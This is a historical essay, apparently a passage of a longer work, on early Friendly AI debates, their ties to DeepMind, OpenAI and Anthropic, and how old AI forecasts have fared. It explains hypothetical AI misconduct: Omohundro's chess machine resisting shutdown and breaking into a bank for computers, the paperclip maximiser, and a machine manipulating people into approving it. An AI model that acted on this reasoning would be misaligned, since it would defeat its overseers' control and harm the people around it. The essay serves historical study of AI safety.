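Yudkowsky also proposed a safeguard called a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers would ask the AI to put off a very rapid rise in intelligence until they had caught up. However, an AI would agree to wait only if it were already fairly friendly. He described what the goal system should achieve in much more detail than how to program it. In 2004 he wrote that he had not come close to getting the theory right on this first try.

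### Is a wiser machine a kinder one?

Some of Yudkowsky's contemporaries accepted that rules wouldn't work but were more hopeful about morality. J. Storrs Hall and Peter Voss both wrote notes for the Foresight gathering of May 2000, before Yudkowsky had written about Friendly AI. Hall hoped for machines that would prefer to do the right thing, and Voss asked what values a rational mind would adopt, a question close to Yudkowsky's original position.

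The advantage of their approach is that programmers won't have to choose a morality for everyone else if good reasoning leads very different minds to the same values, or if philosophers can find a sound moral theory. Yudkowsky later replied that moral statements persuade people partly because people share hundreds of emotions that nobody thinks to mention. A human student who hears "be kind" already has most of what they need to understand it, but an AI has only what its programmers put there. Minds might still converge on the same values, but relying on this is risky when a mistake could be fatal.

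In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at answering moral questions, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can settle them, but wouldn't necessarily want what people want. He thought its designers would choose its original motives, and that almost any motive was possible. In the same paper, he argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology.

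His example was a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It doesn't hate anyone and has made no error in reasoning, so making it more intelligent would only make it better at producing paperclips.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should benefit from it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI that began with this goal wouldn't deliberately get rid of it, just as a real friend doesn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He also worried that a superintelligence might create a world that people think they want but later discover lacks something essential. He left open how to define friendliness and how to program it.

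### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky tried to answer the first of these questions in his May 2004 paper. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this wouldn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to ask for box A from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

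He then extended this to everyone. An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. It would give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict, self-contradictory or incomprehensible to the person's present self. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

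In the original version, the AI needed less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky didn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the AI couldn't find enough order in what people wanted, it was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down.

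Two days after writing this, he decided that the rules about influence belonged to a possible future society, not to the program that starts the process. If changing anything took very broad agreement, people might never get rid of the programmers' first mistakes. The program's main job would be to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. He left both the original text and the correction in the paper.

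He had several reasons for preferring this to a list of moral principles. Even if programmers transferred ten human values to an AI perfectly, it would sacrifice all other human values to those ten, and might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. A list would also preserve the moral errors of the people who wrote it, as a list written in an age of slavery would have done. And people who disagreed with the list would have a reason to fight over who wrote the AI.

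To test whether he was being fair, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who honestly feared making a mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to take everyone's wishes into account. He concluded that he should follow the same advice.

The procedure's main drawback is that it guarantees no particular outcome. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would still be selfish after the extrapolation and would vote to exclude the rest. Christian Rovner, the Institute's volunteer coordinator, said this made him very uncomfortable, and objected that the procedure could coerce people who had never agreed to it.

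Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if the programmers wrote a bill of rights into it, they would be imposing their own views on everyone. He guessed that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

He would at most let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could likewise switch the AI off but not steer it. But he expected any good future to contain things that would horrify people today, as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge might therefore reject a good future because it was strange, and might also accept a terrible one because it came with good arguments.

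Yudkowsky worried that people would rather argue about the ideal society than work on the technical problems. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what the procedure would produce had to give the Institute at least $10 for 48 hours of speculation. People could still point out problems for free.

### Who decides, and what comes first

In 2003 Bill Hibbard complained that the Institute neglected politics, and his complaint applies to this proposal too. The AI would consult all of humanity, but a small private team would define the terms, write the program and decide when to run it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that it might shape the whole future. He relied on the programmers to restrain themselves, whereas Hibbard wanted public control. In 2017 Hibbard was still asking for openness about the purpose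 of advanced AI systems, as he records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

Hibbard had also made a simpler proposal about goals in 2001, that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then have making people happy as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that powerful would hardly mistake a picture for a person.

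This answers the literal version of the objection well, but it works less well against a machine that drugs real people into smiling. In 2004 Hibbard replaced his proposal with one in which the machine would learn what counts as happiness from people's agreement, so they could correct it if it counted the wrong things. The change made his design more like Yudkowsky's in that respect, but a clever machine might still learn to manipulate people into agreeing.

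Ben Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky less about goals than about how fast an AI would improve. Goertzel expected slow improvement, which would let programmers build an AI, watch how it behaves and correct it as it learns, without needing a complete theory beforehand. Yudkowsky's insistence on solving Friendliness first makes much more sense if an AI improves too fast for programmers to correct their mistakes.

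When Yudkowsky described his change of plan in 2008, Goertzel commented that Yudkowsky was now doing what was ordinarily called "theoretical AI research", as many academics did, although usually for other reasons. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, objected more strongly in the same discussion. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI.

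Yudkowsky replied that the two problems couldn't be separated, because friendliness ruled out many possible designs from the start and so couldn't be added to a finished AI. Legg said that this didn't change his point. He thought a small group that chose a harder problem and allowed itself fewer methods was unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

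## How did these debates influence later AI safety work?

Legg doubted that Yudkowsky's work would affect the future of humanity. Two years later, he and two colleagues founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything a human brain can do. Yudkowsky affected the future of AI by introducing the founders to their first major investor, rather than by publishing a theory of Friendliness.

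Historians can usually check records of grants, jobs, meetings and citations for evidence of influence. A similarity between an argument from 2000 and one from 2020 is much weaker evidence, because people who think about the same problem often reach the same idea independently.

### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, according to Timelines, Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. The fundraiser reached the limit by 19 February 2006, and Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisors the same month. He, and later his foundation, kept supporting the Institute until 2015.

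Thiel had been on the programme of Foresight's September 2000 meeting, two places ahead of Yudkowsky. No record of a conversation between them there has turned up, so any link between that afternoon and the money is speculative.

The Institute also co-founded the Singularity Summit, a public conference held seven times between May 2006 and October 2012. The first took place at Stanford, with Kurzweil as the lead speaker and Douglas Hofstadter second. *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's blog post, praises Hofstadter for asking for much more rigorous discussion and finds little "science" in the ideas so far. It also says that Drexler looked very bored and didn't come back after lunch, and that Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described his team's robot car and said little about the singularity.

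The audience for these debates still grew. In its invitation *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010), the Foresight Institute told members that the San Francisco Summit might draw 1,100 people, compared with the 200 it had invited to Palo Alto in 2000. Many of Foresight's leaders and members planned to go, so the two audiences overlapped. Foresight suggested the hallway to anyone bored by a talk, and Hanson and others had enjoyed the hallway most ten years earlier.

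Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's executive producer from 2010, later organised some of the EA Global conferences for effective altruists, people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. According to Timelines, EA Global took on some of the Summit's characteristics.

Foresight Institute's own later work on AI had less to do with safety. It held a conference in 2010 on the synergy between molecular manufacturing and AGI, and workshops in 2016 and 2017 on AI for scientific progress and for atomic precision. Judging by their titles, it was mainly pursuing Drexler's original interest in machines that help with design.

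### Recruits from a blog

In 2003 Yudkowsky hoped to attract brilliant programmers with a book about rationality, which he ended up writing as blog posts. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used his posts there as the starting material for a new site, LessWrong, in February 2009. He finished the main series of posts, known as the Sequences, that April.

The Institute kept track of this route into safety work. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, it called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute there. The online and offline groups also mixed. *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), a notice on LessWrong, mentions a meetup of dozens of readers at the previous year's Summit. Several of the Institute's larger donors first came across it through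 Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a detail the Institute had little reason to invent because it hoped to look respectable.

The Institute still spent some of its money on building AI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an AGI project that Goertzel directed, and eleven interns worked on it that summer. Goertzel stepped down as the Institute's research director in 2010, after the Institute had lost interest in OpenCog. In April 2013 the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

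The closest descendant of the seed AI debate is in this mathematics. Yudkowsky had worried in 2001 that an AI might damage its goals while rewriting itself. In a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents, he and Marcello Herreshoff imagined a system that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. They asked whether it could approve a successor that works the same way:

1. Both systems reason from the same axioms.
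2. To approve the successor without checking every future action, the first system must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
3. That amounts to proving that its own axioms can be trusted.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this claim, it is true" only for claims it can already prove.

The first system therefore has to either check the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, or give the successor weaker axioms. The successor then faces the same problem, and its own successor needs even weaker axioms. The paper offered partial solutions but no complete one. It turned a vague worry from the mailing lists into a problem that a logician could work on. But AI companies went on to build systems that learn from data and don't prove their actions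 safe, so the result has had little direct use.

Outsiders were also examining the Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped match up to $125,000 in donations to it in the winter of 2010–11. A few months later, he corresponded about its work with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on their first phone call. He was therefore close to the debate in 2011, but this isn't evidence that it changed his mind.

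In May 2012, Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the Institute. One of his main objections was that the Institute assumed a powerful AI would act on its own goals. He thought a "tool" might be enough, like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car.

### How DeepMind met its investor

In a common version of the story, DeepMind's founders met Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Documents from that month place Demis Hassabis, the company's future chief executive, on the programme. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview published on 12 August, said he would speak there two days later on the brain as a guide to building AGI. ASIM (2010), the programme of a satellite workshop on transferring minds to machines, also lists him for a ten-minute slot.

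How he got from there to Thiel is less certain. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) told the story in *Ego, fear and money* for the *New York Times*. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, also told it in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine* gives a third version in its summary of Mallaby's book.

| Account | Who introduced them | Where Hassabis met Thiel | Investment |
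|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Yudkowsky | A party at Thiel's San Francisco house | £1.4 million, about $2.25 million |
| Mallaby's interview | Nobody named | At the Summit, with the full pitch at Thiel's house the next day | About $2 million, for half the company |
| Review of Mallaby's book | Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel | Not stated | Not stated |

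The accounts agree on the year and roughly on the amount of money, and two of the three say Yudkowsky made the introduction. Only Mallaby's interview puts the first meeting at the Summit. Metz and colleagues don't mention the Summit. They quote Hassabis saying that he spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess to get Thiel's interest, because he knew Thiel loved the game. The founders therefore probably reached Thiel through the Summit and the people around it, but it is less certain that they met him there.

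Mallaby says DeepMind had "no plan B" for funding, because nobody else was crazy enough to back a company whose first product was more than a decade away. People sometimes name Tallinn as another founding investor, but he wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent.

DeepMind's founders already planned to build AGI when they went to the Summit in San Francisco to find money for it. The company did not build anything like a seed AI. Its first well-known system learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, which is much closer to Matt Gingell's "burbling infant" of May 2000 than to Yudkowsky's codic cortex. This is only a resemblance, since no document connects DeepMind with Gingell's posts and academic researchers had been developing such learning methods for decades.

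DeepMind's founders acted on their worries about safety when they sold the company to Google for about $650 million. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI work. Facebook offered the founders more money but wouldn't accept the conditions. Metz and colleagues say all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, but they don't say he persuaded them to ask for the board.

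Thiel's investment also led, less directly, to other laboratories. Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. When Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth, Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow him there. Musk invested in DeepMind, lost his influence when Google bought it, and helped found OpenAI in 2015. Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. There is good evidence for each step, but Yudkowsky's introduction does very little to explain the founding of Anthropic.

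Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives Yudkowsky more credit. In 2023 he wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing a man who by then wanted AGI research to stop.

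### Why a chess program might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a conclusion much like Yudkowsky's through economics. In 2007 he gave talks on it at Stanford and at Foresight's Vision Weekend, the successor to its Senior Associates gatherings. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set it out for the first academic conference on AGI.

Omohundro considered a system that has a goal and chooses whatever action best serves it. Improving itself would make the system better at reaching its goal for the rest of its existence, so almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. Yudkowsky had planned to build self-improvement into a seed AI, but Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system would improve itself even if nobody had asked it to.

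Omohundro then asked what the system would turn itself into. Suppose it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive round in circles, wasting petrol and time. According to a theorem in economics, a system can rule out all such losses only by acting as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives each possible future a score. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove these weaknesses by adopting an explicit utility function. He expected it to then protect that function for the same reason that Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a friendly AI to stay friendly. He concluded that people should choose the function before the system chose one for itself.

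The other drives arise because a system needs resources to do anything, so it has reasons to use them efficiently, avoid losing them and get more. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to win games of chess. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it would win 10,000 more games if left running, and somebody comes to switch it off. Doing nothing would win it no more games, while resisting with even a 1 per cent chance of success would win it 100 on average, so it resists. By the same reasoning, it would break into a bank to pay for more computers, unless its designers had given it some respect for property.

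These are tendencies that a designer can counteract. Omohundro suggested giving AIs altruistic goals and a society that reliably punishes bad behaviour, because even a psychopath will behave if crime brings no benefit. Since people would be too weak to enforce the rules, other AIs would have to do it, under a kind of constitution. Drexler had proposed much the same in 1986. Both proposals are weak if one AI becomes far more capable than the rest.

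The argument also depends on what goals a system has. The driver in the example loses nothing if they enjoy driving, so a system can avoid waste without having any particular goal, or any goal about the distant future. Surviving until tomorrow doesn't help a program whose only goal is to find the best move in the current position. The drives apply most clearly to a system that has long-term goals and can pursue them in many ways. Whether advanced AI has to be like that became one of the main questions in the field.

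The 2007 talk at Foresight also shows that AI and nanotechnology were still closely linked. Omohundro thought that whichever came first would produce the other within a few years. He used the designs in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* to estimate that a computer drawing one kilowatt could contain ten billion processors, each doing a billion operations a second. That makes 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times the larger of the two brain estimates in the notes for the 2000 gathering.

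### Into the textbooks

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the standard university textbook on AI. Its third edition came out in December 2009 and, according to Timelines, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. The passage is short and appears near the end of the book, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. It also includes Omohundro's chess machine and a version of Minsky's story about the AI and the mathematical problem. This put Minsky on the same side as Yudkowsky, who had dismissed him in 2000.

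A citation shows that Russell and Norvig knew the argument and thought students should too, but it isn't evidence that many students read that far or that any of them went into safety research as a result.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew much more heavily on the earlier debates. Bostrom had written on the Extropians list and spoken at Foresight, and his book discusses Omohundro's drives and coherent extrapolated volition at length. He also restated the old argument about speed as a simple ratio:

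rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or the AI itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does most of the improving, optimisation power grows with its ability. Its ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant (k = 1 in the earlier model), and explosively if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to ability (k = 2). Hanson's engineer, who finds each improvement harder than the last, faces rising recalcitrance. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance didn't settle the 1998 argument, because nobody had measured either quantity, but it let newcomers see what the argument was about without reading the mailing lists.

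Musk recommended the book to his followers that August. According to Metz and colleagues, he had already heard the basic worry from Hassabis about two years earlier.

### Drexler's alternative to the single agent

In 2019, after years of saying little about AI in public, Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In it, he questioned the assumption, shared by Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that advanced AI will be a single agent that improves itself.

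Drexler proposed looking at how people actually develop AI. Developers can automate the work one task at a time, including preparing data, designing experiments and testing results. Each automated task becomes a service that takes a request, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, delivers a result and stops. Better services help developers produce the next generation of services, so the process feeds back on itself, although no program in it rewrites its own code or needs long-term goals. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services", which is a form of what Yampolskiy calls indirect recursion.

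Suppose that producing a new version of an AI takes 100 days: 80 days of work that automated services can do and 20 days of human review. If each generation of services works twice as fast as the last, successive versions take 100, 60, 40 and 30 days. The time per version approaches 20 days but can't fall below that while people keep their review. In Drexler's picture they can keep it, because nothing in the system has a reason to stop them.

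The idea clearly derives from the market of simple programs in *Engines of Creation*. It also resembles Drexler's 2004 move from self-copying assemblers to fixed factories. In both cases he took a dangerous ability out of a single device and spread it across a process that people control.

The main objection is about incentives. A company that drops the 20-day review will overtake one that keeps it, and Vinge had said in 1993 that competition would favour machines without restrictions. Many customers would also rather hand over a whole job than coordinate fifty services. Drexler accepted that people could build agents out of such services, but argued that they wouldn't have to in order to get the benefits, and that a world already full of capable services would be better able to deal with a dangerous agent. This is a good answer to the claim that a self-improving agent is inevitable, but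 not to the fear that somebody will build one anyway.

Eric Drexler has continued the argument in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. He treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to problems, and asks what they should do with a great deal of it. He also looks for arrangements that powerful governments and companies would want for their own reasons. The essays are abstract, and he leaves many practical questions to other people.

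### The dispute over origins

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the most critical account of this history in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They group seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, Rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same beliefs lie behind both the race to build AGI and the fear that it will destroy humanity. They want developers to build systems with a definite purpose because, they argue, engineers can't properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

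There is good evidence for some of this influence. The Extropians were transhumanists, Yudkowsky developed his early ideas on their list, and MIRI acknowledges that its founders wanted to speed up AI. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel shared a panel at the 2009 Summit with Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, and said that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to join in and "save the world". The vocabulary has also lasted. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

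The link to eugenics is real but looser. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist, and transhumanists share his hope of improving human beings. But the strength of Good's and Omohundro's arguments doesn't depend on anything Huxley wrote. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are asking who decided to build AGI and who will bear the consequences, and that a sound argument about chess machines doesn't settle either question.

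Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) focuses more on whether the promises are true. Becker opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality (Farrell, 2025, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*). In an extract in Big Think, Becker puzzles over Thiel's strange readings of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he recalls Kurzweil's 2009 claim that by 2024 technology would be able to return Kurzweil to a biological age of forty. That claim counts against Kurzweil's judgement, but much less against Hanson or against Yudkowsky's later warnings, which didn't depend on it.

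The historian W. Patrick McCray had already offered a less hostile account in *The Visioneers* (2013). A "visioneer", from "visionary" and "engineer", imagines a sweeping technological future, does some of the technical work and promotes that future to the public. McCray's main examples are Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies. *The Limits to Growth*, a report that predicted shortages and collapse, strongly affected Drexler as a student in the 1970s, and he looked for a way to avoid them, first in space and then in molecular machines. On this account, fear of scarcity did more than eugenics to bring the nanotechnologists together. The two explanations are compatible, since McCray was writing about space and nanotechnology, and the Extropians had other sources.

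Defenders of transhumanism object to the TESCREAL grouping. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2023, saying that it treated people with very different politics as one conspiracy and ignored transhumanism's left-wing tradition. The arguments between Hanson, More, Goertzel and Yudkowsky partly support this objection, because these men agreed on little except that the subject was important. Critics can answer that agreeing on what is important is what makes a movement. They also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, but this is hard to reconcile with the current position of MIRI, which wants all development towards superintelligence to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem.

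Others say the worry is older than any of these groups. Good wrote in the 1950s about giving machines the aim of serving people. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the problem, but nobody is known to have founded one. The futurists' Singularity Institute was the first organisation to put people to work on it full-time.

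Another reply is that much of today's safety research came out of machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, asks, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase while crossing a room. It says researchers can study such accidents without imagining a superintelligence, and it lists the "futurist community" as one of several neighbouring groups. Yet one of its authors, Paul Christiano, had taken part in MIRI's first mathematical workshop in November 2012.

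The following year, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three others published a method for teaching a system goals that are hard to write down. A person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better one in each pair. A program learns to predict these choices, and the system trains against its predictions. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The method resembles Yudkowsky's earlier idea that an AI should treat what people tell it as evidence about what they want, but the paper takes its methods from earlier work in machine learning. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on why getting the goals wrong is a concern.

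## Which of the early predictions have held up?

Several people in these debates made predictions specific enough to check. They predicted when AI would match people, whether nanotechnology would help, what kind of program the AI would be, how many people would build it, and how fast it would then improve.

### The date of human-level AI

Forecasts of the date usually started from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives a high estimate based on counting signals. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second. At 5 bits a signal, that comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make one signal detectable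 above the noise.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, whose work robots could already imitate. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

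This assumes that programmers could replace the rest of the brain with equally efficient code. Bostrom thought that was reasonable, since evolution has probably optimised simple vision more thoroughly than abstract thought. But Moravec had already revised his figure upwards. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1970s he estimated 10^12 operations a second, which people considered "horribly pessimistic" because AI researchers' computers then managed only a million.

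The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom assumed speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, so supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers reached both estimates on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

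Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that hardware capable of this would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s". This has also held up fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 at about $2,000, does roughly 10^14 simple calculations a second, although these aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

The early estimates were much more accurate about computer hardware than about what people would be able to do with it. When Bostrom updated his paper in 2005, a computer had already passed Moravec's figure for human-level hardware, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

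In his abstract, Bostrom outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will exist "within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. In 2008 he added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent.

| Prediction | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958: a really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Too early |
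| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | Roughly right, if his estimate of the brain is |
| Bostrom, 1998: the case for superintelligence | By about 2033 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: a self-improving AI | 2005 to 2010 | Too early |

The open predictions look more plausible than they did ten years ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. But nobody has built a superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

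### Nanotechnology

Drexler's loop depended on assemblers to build the fast computers that AI would run on. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and atomically precise machines played no part in producing today's AI. Researchers have been able to position single atoms with a scanning probe microscope since 1989, and chipmakers can lay down some materials one atomic layer at a time. Neither technique can build whatever a designer specifies or produce a machine that copies itself.

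AI companies use chips made by lithography, in which light projects a pattern onto silicon. In 1998 Bostrom listed extreme ultraviolet light among the ways to make smaller circuits, and manufacturers now use it for the most advanced chips. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a footnote about the longer term. He was more hopeful about nanotechnology in 2005, when he wrote that it had "begun to pick up steam", but much of the field's funding went into new materials and ordinary chemistry.

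Bostrom also thought mature nanotechnology could make it possible to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Uploading of this kind remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many. Traders in the Foresight Institute's betting market gave uploading slightly better than even odds of coming before AI, and they now seem to have been wrong.

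So far AI has helped molecular design more than molecular machines have helped AI. Drexler began his book with the difficulty of designing proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. This supports step 1 of Drexler's argument, in which software gradually takes over molecular design, though designed proteins have not yet led to assemblers.

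Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, and powerful AI has come first. They can't take much credit for the order, because assemblers turned out to be harder to build than many people at Foresight had expected.

### The kind of system

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand and rewrite its own source code. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and the program that runs one is fairly short. Most of a network's ability comes from its weights, billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand or can read as a programmer reads code. Developers usually improve on such a system by changing the way they train it and training a new one.

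In 1998 Bostrom came closer than Yudkowsky to describing this approach. He thought programmers could make machines "learn in the same way a child does", with only a few learning rules and very little built-in knowledge. He made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's rules well enough by about 2012.

Bostrom was wrong about which learning rule would work. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". In 2012, AlexNet, a network of about 650,000 neurons trained by backpropagation, won a major image-recognition contest.

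Bostrom also objected that someone would have to supply the right answer for every output. For language, developers solved this easily by training the network to predict the next word of existing text, so the text itself supplies the answer. A language model therefore learns mostly from what people have written, whereas Bostrom imagined a machine that would learn from the adults and objects around it.

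Matt Gingell was right about starting with a general learner. Language models learned to program from examples of code, without anyone designing a codic cortex for them. Machines that converse well also arrived before machines that could do engineering unaided, which undermines Drexler's expectation that engineering might be easier for a machine than conversation. Developers then used the same kind of model for programming.

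But Gingell may have been too quick to dismiss self-improvement at the level of source code. Developers now use language models as agents that write code, run it, check the result and try again. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own systems in May 2026.

One of Anthropic's regular tests looks a lot like the early rounds of Yudkowsky's loop. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

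However, Claude isn't rewriting itself in this test. Even when it works on the training code for a future Claude, the improvement appears only after the company trains the new model. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursion, since people still direct the work and decide what to train.

Agents have also run a more open-ended project, in which Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

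The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The work is quite strong evidence that an AI can search for a solution when someone has defined success, but weaker evidence that it could decide what to work on.

### The size of the team

Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a small private team, and Hanson from many small insights across a large community. Moravec emphasised hardware, arguing that AI had improved at the same pace as researchers' computers. In March 1998, in an exchange preserved by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hanson asked him whether this meant that progress would speed up greatly by "giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest".

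Companies have since given their researchers enormous computing power, but they haven't fired the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. One in ten used more than $7,000. For every hour that people in the research organisation worked, agents ran for 3.1 hours.

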